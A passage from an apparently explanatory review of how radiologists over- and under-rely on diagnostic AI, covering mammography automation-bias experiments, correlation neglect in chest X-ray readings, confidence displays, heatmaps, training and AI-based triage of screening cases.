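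The hospital could also have software check whether each image resembles the AI's training images and return unfamiliar ones to a radiologist. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes this as a way to avoid much of the danger if the check is reliable and few cases are unfamiliar.

Both replies help, but local retraining needs correct diagnoses, which can take years to confirm in screening. Dvijotham and colleagues had 39 months of follow-up for the British women. In the meantime, a hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the automated cases. If it checked 200 examinations from the low band, it could expect to find about two errors at the old rate and six at the new one, assuming the radiologists missed none. That difference might raise suspicion but would hardly be enough to confirm that the error rate had risen. In screening,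 where errors in the lowest band should be much rarer, the sample would need to include many thousands of examinations.

### What the AI doesn't know about the patient

If no radiologist reads a patient's examination, she also loses the benefit of what the radiologist would have known about her. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that AI recognises patterns across populations, and that only a physician can use these to make a decision about one person. If a woman tells the technologist about a new lump and AI alone clears her mammogram, a letter saying the result is normal could delay the tests she needs.

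A hospital can partly solve this by using more than the AI's score to allocate cases. For example, it could send every woman with a symptom, a breast implant or a previous cancer to a radiologist. This works only if someone has recorded the information and thought to include it. The score can reflect some differences between patients even without their details. CoDoC was not given the women's ages, but it deferred to radiologists more often for women over 70, for whom the diagnostic program raised far more false alarms than the radiologists did. CoDoC recovered much of the lost accuracy in this group but still did not beat the radiologists, so simply sending them all women over 70 might have worked better.

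The objection is strongest in diagnosis, where the same shadow can mean different things in two patients. It is weaker for routine screening of women without symptoms, where radiologists also rely mostly on the images and previous mammograms.

### Who decides when to trust the allocation

Critics can also say that separation only shifts the problem of trust to someone else. A manager or a committee must decide whether the AI can read the low band alone, and may be swayed by a confident salesperson or a shortage of staff. They must also choose how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one cancer. In the invented example, that choice determined who read 600 of the 1,000 examinations.

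This is true, but the committee has an easier task than the radiologist. It needs to know only how often the AI is right about a kind of image, not whether it is right about a particular one. It can also take months to decide, consult a statistician and publish its reasons.

A committee's mistakes are more serious, however. Radiologists who trust a program too much do so in different cases and to different degrees, so one may catch what another would have missed. A committee that trusts the program too much makes the same mistake for every patient in the band. The committee therefore needs better evidence than past records can provide, and screening trials that sort mammograms by AI score have begun to supply some.

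## Whether radiologists rely on AI too much or too little

Advocates of appropriate trust and advocates of separate tasks agree that radiologists often gain less from AI than they could, but they disagree about why. Trust that matches AI's capability should improve radiologists' diagnoses if they trust it too much or too little now, but it may not if their mistakes have little to do with trust. The evidence seems to conflict. In some experiments, radiologists made errors by following AI, while in a much larger one they gave its predictions too little weight.

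### Following wrong suggestions

The best-known evidence of over-reliance comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, and showed them a category that a new AI product had supposedly suggested. There was no such product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

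| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But these figures probably exaggerate over-reliance, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion. A right suggestion can correct a radiologist who would have chosen the wrong category. If the inexperienced group would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly alone, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 45 percentage points instead of 60, and right suggestions raised it by 15.

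Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave doctors the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez reports that it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. If so, part of the problem is how doctors take advice in general, and lowering their trust in AI would address that only indirectly.

### Missing cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

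A radiologist can also rely too much on software when it marks nothing. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports signs of this with older software. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with CAD, and 19 others judged them without it. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers chose the cases so that CAD was wrong about an unusually large share. The readers with CAD found fewer cancers on average, and the difference was greatest for cancers that CAD had not marked correctly. Some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups of readers.

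Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided this weakness by having the same ten British screening readers interpret 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that the AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from roughly ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases less often and for less time when they had the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They seem to have searched less carefully because the AI had marked nothing.

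This is strong evidence that over-reliance can occur, though from only ten readers. It doesn't show that AI makes radiologists worse overall, because the 60 cases contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of the cancers that an AI marks when she reads unaided and 90% when she sees the marks. For the cancers it leaves unmarked, suppose her sensitivity falls from 71% to 39%, as in the experiment. Out of 100 cancers, she would find:

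| AI's record on the 100 cancers | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marks 85, misses 15 | 79 | 82 |
| Marks 60, misses 40 | 76 | 70 |

She relies on the AI equally in both rows, but this helps patients in the first and harms them in the second. With these figures, she would find more cancers with the AI than without it as long as it missed fewer than about 24 in 100.

A study with fewer planted errors might therefore find that the same behaviour helps. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions as they read mammograms with and without an approved AI product that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The AI made them more accurate and helped them focus more on suspicious areas, according to RSNA (2025). Marks that draw the eye towards a cancer can presumably also draw it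 away from an unmarked one, so the two eye-tracking studies are compatible.

### Giving good predictions too little weight

The main evidence that radiologists rely on AI too little comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, first released in 2023 and revised in August 2026). This project is separate from the experiment with Wikipedia statements. Rajpurkar is one of the paper's four authors, so the study isn't independent of his proposal to give radiologists and AI separate tasks.

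The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and used chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with AI predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. For each possible finding, they estimated its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Since many such findings have no definitive test, the researchers judged every answer against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

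Most participants saw each patient only once. But 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without AI and then with it. These two groups show how a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changes when she sees the AI's prediction.

The AI was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 that gives a probability for each finding. It agreed with the experts more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Yet showing its predictions to radiologists did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they used the predictions enough to shrink the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the average distance between the radiologists' answers and the experts' by 4%. History can help explain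 an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough.

The average effect of AI was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also did better with AI when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

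To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. They used an equation in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the patient has the condition:

log-odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from her own reading)

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1, provided she counts only what the AI's evidence adds to her own. The radiologists' estimated *b* was 0.26 and their *d* was 0.88, so they gave their own opinion most of its full weight but the AI's evidence only about a quarter. If a condition has a 50% chance of being present and the AI puts it at 80%, a radiologist with this *b* would treat the prediction as if it were 59%.

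This is under-reliance, but under-reliance can't explain why uncertain AI predictions sometimes made the radiologists' decisions worse. A radiologist who adjusts her judgment in the right direction but not far enough will benefit less than she should. But whenever the AI changes her decision, an ideal radiologist would have changed it too. If giving the AI too little weight were her only error, it would never have led her from a right decision to a wrong one.

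### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists also treat their own reading and the AI's as independent. Economists call a similar error correlation neglect. A radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings would be.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone reads the X-ray. The radiologist then puts the chance at 70%, and the AI separately puts it at 80%. In odds, these are 7:3 and 4:1. If the two had used completely different evidence, she could multiply the odds to get 28:3, or about 90%.

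Now suppose both of them detected the same shadow, which alone raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. The radiologist also knows about a cough, which brings her odds to 7:3. The AI has also detected a faint texture that she can't see, which doubles its odds to 4:1. If she multiplies 7:3 by 4:1, she counts the shadow twice. Dividing the result by two corrects this and gives 14:3, or about 82%.

In practice, nobody can itemise the evidence like this. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, provide a formula that needs only the overlap λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person and the AI are equally capable, the right method is to add their log-odds and multiply the sum by 1/(1 + λ). For estimates of 70% and 80%, this gives:

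| Overlap | Correct combined estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 78% |

In the last row, the combined estimate is lower than the AI's 80% because a reader with nearly the same evidence was less sure.

In these examples, double-counting makes the radiologist too confident in a conclusion that is probably right. It can also move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition and the AI gives a particular patient a 35% chance of having it, which on its own is a reason for more suspicion. But the radiologist has already put the chance at 60% because of a prominent shadow, and the AI tends to score such shadows higher than that when they are real. Suppose that out of 100 patients she rates at 60%, the AI scores 20 at about 35%, and only nine of those 20 have the condition. She should then lower her estimate from 60% to 45%. Treating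 the AI's score as independent evidence would lead her to raise it instead, to 76% if she gives the AI full weight and to about 64% with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

The radiologists' answers fit this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although an ideal reader would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent, and measured how the AI changed the distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the experts' verdict of 0 or 1:

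| If she treats the evidence as independent | Share of readings | Change in distance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| She moves the right way, but no further than she should | 25.1% | −0.095 (better) |
| She moves the right way, but may go too far | 52.4% | +0.032 (worse) |
| She moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 (worse) |

The large improvement in a quarter of the readings almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest.

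These results call for some caution, because the researchers registered the experiment in advance but not the method they used to identify the errors in reasoning, and because their estimate of *b* depends on the version of the model. The estimate was 0.53 in a version without double-counting, but that version fitted the data much less well, and in that version too, radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The researchers considered whether radiologists might just be reluctant to rule out a finding, perhaps for fear of being sued. This can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

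### Why the right level of trust would not cure double-counting

A radiologist may know exactly how reliable the AI is and still double-count evidence, because she can't work out from its reliability how much its evidence overlaps with her own.

In their model, Kong and colleagues separate a person's awareness of overlap from her trust in the AI. Her awareness determines how far she corrects for shared evidence. Her trust, written β, is the weight she gives to the AI's evidence, so it is closer to what other researchers call reliance. She gives that evidence full weight at β = 1 and half weight at β = 0.5. If she ignores overlap completely, she adds β times the AI's log-odds to her own.

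Suppose two patients each start with a 50% chance of pneumonia, and the radiologist then estimates 70% for both, while the AI estimates 80%. The radiologist and the AI used different evidence for the first patient, but both relied partly on the same shadow for the second, as in the earlier example.

| | Correct estimate | Her estimate at full trust | Her estimate at half trust |
|---|---|---|---|
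| Different evidence | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Shared shadow | 82% | 90% | 82% |

Full trust in the AI gives the right answer only for the first patient, and half trust only for the second. Because the AI is equally reliable in both cases, a radiologist who matched her trust to its capability would have no reason to treat them differently.

Trusting the AI more can make a radiologist's estimate less accurate. In the example where she should lower her estimate from 60% to 45%, she raised it to about 64% while giving the AI too little weight. If a training course persuaded her to give the AI full weight without teaching her about overlap, she would raise her estimate to 76%.

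Kong and colleagues find the same result for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a reader is right 84% of the time alone, an AI is right 69% of the time, and she already has 90% of the AI's evidence. By their formula, her accuracy will fall to about 83% if she ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight, but will barely fall if she gives it half weight. Giving the AI less weight therefore prevents most of this small loss, even though all the evidence it gave her is genuine. With a more capable AI, the same low weight would waste much of the AI's value.

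Their own data come from quiz questions, not radiology, and support only part of the theory. The 315 people in the analysis, who answered questions with a chatbot's help, gave the AI's evidence about 29% of the weight it deserved. But they did not completely ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. That overlap was only about 7% for one chatbot and 13% for the other, which made people's awareness of it hard to measure. Overlap is probably larger in radiology, where the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists' and the AI's assessments tended to rise and fall together even among patients with the same correct diagnosis.

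Advocates of appropriate trust can reasonably reply that Lee and See wanted users to know how automation works as well as how often it succeeds. A radiologist who knows that the AI has reacted to the same shadow she is looking at can discount its agreement. But this knowledge would improve her diagnosis even if her trust in the AI stayed the same, so the reply is a better argument for showing her what the AI has used than for adjusting how much she trusts it.

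### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The same radiologists can rely on AI too much and too little on the same day. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is usually cited for over-reliance, but it contains evidence of under-reliance too. When the AI suggestion was right, the inexperienced radiologists chose another category about 20% of the time, and the very experienced ones about 18% of the time.

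Which error looks more important depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists kept the same error rates with a more accurate system. Out of 100 mammograms, they would make these errors:

| Suggestions | Errors after a right suggestion | Errors after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 70 right, 30 wrong (as in the last 40 mammograms) | 14 | 24 |
| 95 right, 5 wrong | 19 | 4 |

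In the first row, most errors follow wrong suggestions. In the second, nearly five times as many errors follow right suggestions as wrong ones, although the radiologists behave in the same way. The comparison is rough, since their behaviour would probably change as they got used to a better system. Some errors would also matter little, such as choosing category 1 instead of 2, since the woman returns to routine screening either way.

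The studies also define the error differently. Dratsch and colleagues counted wrong answers after wrong suggestions, which can reveal over-reliance even in a radiologist who rejects too much good advice overall. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average weight radiologists gave the AI across all cases, and a low average can hide cases in which they relied on it too much. Their AI also gave its actual probability estimates instead of a category, so a prediction of 50% wasn't a wrong suggestion, yet it still made radiologists less accurate.

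The form of an AI's output also affects how radiologists use it. CheXpert gave radiologists the probability of a finding but did not mark where to look on the image, so the chest X-ray experiment could not measure how such marks help or mislead them.

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong AI suggestions. But when Yu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the chest X-ray data, neither radiologists' experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit from using it. These results are compatible because a radiologist who is slow to change her mind avoids some of the AI's errors but also misses some of its corrections, so she may be no better off overall.

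The effect of AI varied between radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues report that about 48% of those in the chest X-ray experiment became more accurate with AI. They also cite a 2026 study by Martin that found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately. If that result holds up, a hospital could learn more about who benefits from AI by asking radiologists to estimate their own accuracy than by looking at their years of experience.

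Radiology residents in a recent study neither blindly accepted nor generally rejected the output of BreastView, a commercial AI program. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents rated 112 mammography examinations, then rated them again four weeks later, when they could see both BreastView's output and their own earlier ratings. They changed 216 of 2,230 ratings (9.7%). Of these changes, 131 brought the rating closer to the opinion of two experts and 80 took it further away.

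With AI, the residents also spotted more of the most suspicious cases. They gave a category of 4 or 5 to 82.3% of the breasts that the experts had placed in those categories, up from 72.0% without it. The program therefore helped on balance, but more than a third of the changes were for the worse. Nobody reread the examinations without AI, so some of the changes may have come from rereading rather than from the program.

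### How much of the problem is trust

Cîrlig and colleagues asked the residents to give a reason whenever they changed a rating or their confidence in it. Of the 216 changed ratings, the residents attributed 79 to the AI highlighting something they had overlooked and 70 to trusting the AI over their first judgment. The rest had other or unclear reasons. Trust therefore seems to explain only some of the changes, since a resident who can see a finding once the AI marks it doesn't need to trust the AI.

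Trust was more strongly linked to confidence. In 325 readings, the residents changed their confidence but not their rating, and they attributed 83% of these changes to trust in the AI. Across all readings, confidence rose 372 times and fell 57 times. But the residents may not have become much more accurate. The share of their ratings that exactly matched the experts' rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could easily be due to chance.

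Distrust does not obviously explain under-reliance either. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's track record and 50 examples of its output before they started. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in clinical practice. They could have thought well of the AI and still given it too little weight because they overrated their own reading. But these answers show what they believed about the AI, not how far they trusted it.

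Trust is a more natural explanation for the results of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who began with ten correct suggestions to make the system credible. But every radiologist saw those ten suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much the resulting trust contributed. The researchers would have needed a second group who saw the system make mistakes from the start and then received the same 12 wrong suggestions. If that group had followed the wrong suggestions just as often, misplaced trust would be a poor explanation.

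## Whether confidence scores, explanations and training improve reliance

Better design might prevent some of the errors radiologists make with AI, even if misplaced trust causes only part of them. Jorritsma and colleagues proposed showing radiologists the program's confidence, the reasons for each decision, how the program works and how well it has performed. Researchers have since tested some version of each idea. The most useful tests include wrong advice, because a display can make radiologists follow the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors.

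### Showing how sure the AI is

Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues tested a mammography tool that indicates when radiologists should not rely on it. They presented the results at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2026. Standard tools score how likely cancer is, but this one also puts each mammogram in one of three zones (Hall 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*). The AI's positive results are reliable in the first zone, and its negative results are reliable in the second. In the third, the tool suggests that radiologists use their own judgment.

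| | Sensitivity | Share of cleared cases without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with zones | 95% (93% in Hall's summary) | 94.6% |

These gains are large, but the study is hard to interpret. Human readers seem to have taken part, since the comparison includes unassisted reading and Bahl called for larger reader studies, but Hall does not give the number of readers or cases. He reports no significant difference in specificity or in the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well readers distinguish patients with a disease from those without it across all thresholds. Such a large gain in sensitivity would normally raise the AUC, so the study may have been small.

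The test cases must also have included a much higher proportion of cancers than screening does. In the earlier example of 1,000 women, 895 of the 896 whom the reader cleared were healthy, or 99.9%. In this test, the figure for unassisted reading was 66.4%. Hall also doesn't report how readers did when the AI was wrong but the tool rated it reliable, which is when automation bias would do the most harm.

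Radiologists at least know what to do with the zones, whereas a percentage can confuse them. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024), Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues tested a program that finds nodules on lung CT scans and classifies them as benign or malignant. It labelled each classification as low, medium or high confidence and gave the probability that it was right. "High" confidence meant a probability of only 38% for a malignant classification, while "low" confidence meant 94% for a benign one. By these figures, a radiologist who took "high confidence" to mean that a nodule was probably cancer would be wrong more often than right. Participants said the percentages were difficult to interpret.

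### Boxes and comparison images

In 2022, researchers in the United States compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 physicians, most of them still in training. There were 132 radiologists, and the other 88 physicians worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI as good as experts in the field. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

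Some physicians saw a box on the X-ray around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the same diagnosis. The researchers called the boxes local explanations and the comparison images global ones, because the comparisons were meant to show how the AI works in general. But a comparison image also supports one diagnosis, so it is not a global rationale in Jorritsma and colleagues' sense.

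The physicians gave the correct diagnosis this often:

| Explanation | Advice right | Advice wrong | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 92.8% | 23.6% | 75.7% |
| Comparison image | 85.3% | 26.1% | 70.7% |

Boxes worked better than comparison images when the advice was right. Physicians also considered the advice for less time, about 19 seconds with a box and 23 with an image. Accuracy differed most on two cases. With a box, 64% of physicians correctly diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% with an image. For a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach has moved up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from showing physicians where to look rather than from a change in trust.

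When the advice was wrong, the small difference between boxes and images could easily be due to chance. Physicians with boxes did worse on four of the X-rays and better on the other four. By a rough calculation, the true effect of boxes in these cases could be anything from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of six. Even with a loss of 11 points, physicians with boxes would have done better overall, because three-quarters of the advice was right.

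Neither kind of explanation enabled physicians to catch most of the errors in the advice. The advice was right about 75% of the time, so physicians with boxes did no better than if they had accepted all of it, and physicians with comparison images did worse. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind is better than none. It also didn't record physicians' diagnoses before they saw the advice, so some of those who were wrong after wrong advice might have been wrong without it.

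The researchers proposed that boxes worked by increasing "simple trust". They measured this by taking how closely a physician's final diagnosis agreed or disagreed with the AI's and dividing it by the number of seconds she spent considering the advice. A physician who fully adopted the AI's diagnosis after 20 seconds would score 5 (100% ÷ 20), and one who rejected it would get a negative score. Boxes raised the average score by almost the same amount for wrong advice as for right advice.

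Simple trust measures reliance, because it describes what physicians do. The researchers also call it "reliance without verification", but a physician might decide quickly because the box made the advice easier to check. However, boxes raised simple trust scores for wrong advice. If they had only made advice easier to check, physicians should have rejected wrong advice faster, which would have lowered those scores. Boxes therefore seem to have encouraged some agreement regardless of whether the AI was right.

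The AI also displayed a confidence level between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists more than images did only if this level was below 80%. For the other physicians, boxes helped more only if it was 80% or above. But the researchers chose the levels at random, so wrong advice was as likely as right advice to come with high confidence. The experiment can show how physicians react to a confidence level, but not whether an accurate one would help them.

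The physicians did not seem to notice how the explanations affected them. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. This is a problem for designers who rely on interviews and preferences, because a radiologist may like two displays equally but read images better with one of them.

### Explanations and trust

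A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's answer. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Rainey, Bond and colleagues studied how heatmaps affect trust. Their 12 participants were British reporting radiographers, whose extra training qualifies them to write diagnoses of X-rays. Each looked at 18 examinations of the shoulder, arm or hand, first without AI, then with heatmaps, and finally with the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal.

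The radiographers often rejected the AI's heatmaps even though they usually agreed with its verdicts. When they saw an abnormality, 22% of the time the heatmap matched all the areas they had identified, and 46% of the time it matched none. Yet the AI's verdict matched their majority opinion on 26 of the study's 30 examinations. A heatmap that highlights the wrong place could therefore make a radiographer doubt a correct answer.

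The radiographers' trust was higher when they agreed with the AI's heatmaps (correlation 0.58) and verdicts (0.37), but it barely correlated with their willingness to change their minds. They said they would change their diagnosis in only two of 216 readings and might change it in another 35, so there were few changes to correlate with trust. These were also statements of intent, not actual changes to a report.

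Rainey and colleagues had no confirmed diagnoses for these X-rays, so they treated the participants' majority opinion as correct. Their results therefore show that trust followed agreement, but they don't show that it followed accuracy. A radiographer who trusts the AI mainly when it agrees with her will get little help with her own mistakes, because a correct AI disagrees with her when she is wrong.

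Explanations can also reduce trust. In the lung nodule experiment, half of the radiologists saw a description of each nodule's size, solidity, edges and location alongside the program's assessment. Their trust fell significantly as they read the scans, while the other half's did not. Some of them noticed that the program gave different cancer probabilities to nodules with similar descriptions. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the fall in trust may have been appropriate, since the program could well have been inconsistent.

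However, two expert radiologists, not the program, had written the descriptions to simulate an explanation. The program might have treated two similar nodules differently because of a relevant difference that the descriptions left out. If so, the radiologists in the study lost trust because the explanation was incomplete, not because the program was unreliable. The loss of trust also had no significant effect on how often they changed their assessments.

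### Introductory training

All 20 radiologists in the same experiment, from seven Dutch hospitals, began with a tutorial on what the program could and could not do. The tutorial used three scans to show obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules the program had missed. Half of the radiologists also answered four questions about the program and received feedback on their answers.

The tutorial raised participants' average score on 11 questions about the program's abilities from 5.7 to 8.6, and the extra questions made no significant difference. Scores did not rise further after participants had used the program on seven scans, so they seem to have learned more about it from the tutorial than from using it.

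The radiologists' average trust did not change significantly after the tutorial. Ewals and colleagues had predicted it would rise, but a good tutorial might raise some radiologists' trust and lower others', leaving the average unchanged. The trust questionnaire could not show whether each radiologist's trust had moved closer to the program's actual capability.

The radiologists assessed each scan first without the program's output and then with it. In 140 readings, they changed their nodule count 27 times, their estimated probability of cancer 32 times and their follow-up advice 12 times. Seven of the 12 changes in advice corrected an error, one introduced an error, and four replaced one wrong answer with another. The advice was therefore correct in 100 readings with the program, compared with 94 without it.

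It is unclear whether the tutorial contributed to this small improvement, because every radiologist received one. The choice of patients also favoured the program. All seven had lung cancer, so a radiologist who became more cautious after seeing extra marks would usually have been right. The program raised at least one false alarm on four of the scans, but the researchers left radiologists' responses to false alarms for a larger study.

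The program reassured the radiologists more often than it changed their minds. Their confidence in the nodules they had reported rose in 75 of the 140 readings. Some of this increase may have been justified, since a second check makes it less likely that a nodule has gone unnoticed. But a radiologist can feel just as reassured when she and the program have both missed something.

### Feedback on past performance

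Unlike a tutorial, which describes a program's errors in general, feedback can show a radiologist how she handled them. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (2012), De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues gave such feedback to five radiology residents and one experienced radiologist. The six participants read 140 chest X-rays in four sets of 35, first without CAD and then with it. After each set, a researcher went through every case with them and discussed where the nodule was, which marks were correct and how they had responded.

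The readers improved slightly, but by the same amount with CAD as without it, and the changes were not statistically significant:

| AUC | First two sets | Last two sets |
|---|---|---|
| Without CAD | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| With CAD | 0.78 | 0.84 |

CAD added 0.02 to the AUC both before and after most of the feedback. If the readers learned anything, they got better at reading chest X-rays rather than at using CAD. They dismissed 16 correct marks in the first two sets and 16 in the last two. The number of false marks they accepted fell from ten to six, which could easily be due to chance.

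More than three-quarters of the program's correct marks that readers dismissed were on faint nodules. More confidence in the program does not make a faint nodule easier to tell from the tissue around it, though De Boo and colleagues had expected feedback to help readers by giving them that confidence.

Longer training might work better. De Boo and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers improved in sensitivity and specificity after four weeks of training with CAD. In another study, on CT scans of the colon, one day of training raised sensitivity but also increased false alarms and reading times.

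Radiologists might also make better use of AI if they knew how their own accuracy compared with the AI's. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) with eight radiologists and an AI program for diagnosing prostate cancer. In the first round, the radiologists read 75 MRI scans. After making each diagnosis, they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. At least 30 days later, they received figures for their accuracy alone, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help. They then read 100 scans, half of them new, with the AI's answer visible from the start.

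The first round gave participants good reason to follow the AI more often. They were right on 63.2% of scans alone and 66.2% with AI, while the AI alone was right on 69.3%. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 181 of 600 readings, and the AI was right in 109 of these. They switched to its answer in only 29 of the 109, which gives a relative AI reliance of 0.27 on Schemmer and colleagues' measure. In the other 72, their first diagnosis was right and they kept it 64 times, which gives a relative self-reliance of 0.89.

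Their behaviour hardly changed in the second round:

| Final diagnosis correct | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 80% | 82% |
| When the AI was wrong | 35% | 32% |

The comparison is rough because half of the scans in the second round were new. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, the radiologists' accuracy with AI was 65.7% in the first round and 64.7% in the second, while the AI alone scored 70%. The radiologists agreed with the AI slightly more often in the second round but were no more accurate.

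The eight participants' average trust in the AI fell from 3 out of 5 after the first round to 2.5 after the second. Their rating of its accuracy also fell, from 2.4 to 2.1, even though the feedback had included the AI's actual results. With so few participants, these falls may mean little. But agreement with the AI rose slightly, so this is another example of trust and reliance moving in different directions.

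The experiment can't isolate the effect of the feedback, because Chen and colleagues introduced it when they began showing the AI's answer first. They attribute the rise in agreement to the new order. Feedback could have encouraged the radiologists to think more carefully while the early answer encouraged them to agree, and the two effects could have cancelled out. To separate them, researchers would need one group that received only the feedback and another that only saw the AI's answer first.

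### Deleting the AI's answer or drawing a box

Radiologists may also respond to an AI result differently if they expect it to stay in the patient's file. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first time, they had no AI. The other three times, they saw made-up AI results, which included eight false alarms and four missed abnormalities.

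The researchers varied whether the radiologists believed the AI's results would be saved, and whether a box marked the suspicious region. Mark Watts, an imaging specialist who founded an AI company, writes in an article for his profession that wrong results influenced the radiologists less when they thought the results would be deleted. He also reports that a box improved their performance whether the AI was right or wrong.

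Watts suggests that saving the AI's result puts pressure on radiologists to agree with it, because any disagreement becomes part of the record and a lawyer might later ask about it. A radiologist could then rely on the AI without trusting it, ordering the scan to protect herself even if she thought the AI was wrong. Changing the AI's design to influence her trust would not address that pressure, but changing the record-keeping rules might.

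He also argues that a box makes a false alarm easier to reject. A radiologist told only that there is a suspicious nodule in the upper right lung has to search the whole area, but a box lets her look at the marked spot and recognise that it is a blood vessel. It is less obvious how a box would help when the AI misses a nodule, since there would be nothing to mark.

The experiment with 220 physicians found no such benefit from boxes after wrong advice, but it compared them with example images rather than no explanation, so the two results don't conflict. Bernstein and colleagues called theirs a pilot study. It had six radiologists and 12 wrong results, so each arrangement produced only 72 responses to wrong advice. The radiologists also saw the same X-rays four times and may have remembered some.

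Deleting the AI's results would also prevent a hospital from working out how often its radiologists had followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice. The hospital could store a copy outside the patient's file for this purpose, but the radiologists would probably know about it, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would still feel free to disagree with the AI.

### Checking reports that AI has drafted

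For a radiologist, correcting an AI-drafted report is a different task from considering a mark on an image. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies from across medicine. In 11 of them, AI produced material such as clinical notes, patient histories or billing codes for a person to check and approve. Only four of the 11 measured output quality against a known correct answer. Nine used interviews, observation or other qualitative methods, which can show whether staff find a tool useful but not how many errors they overlook.

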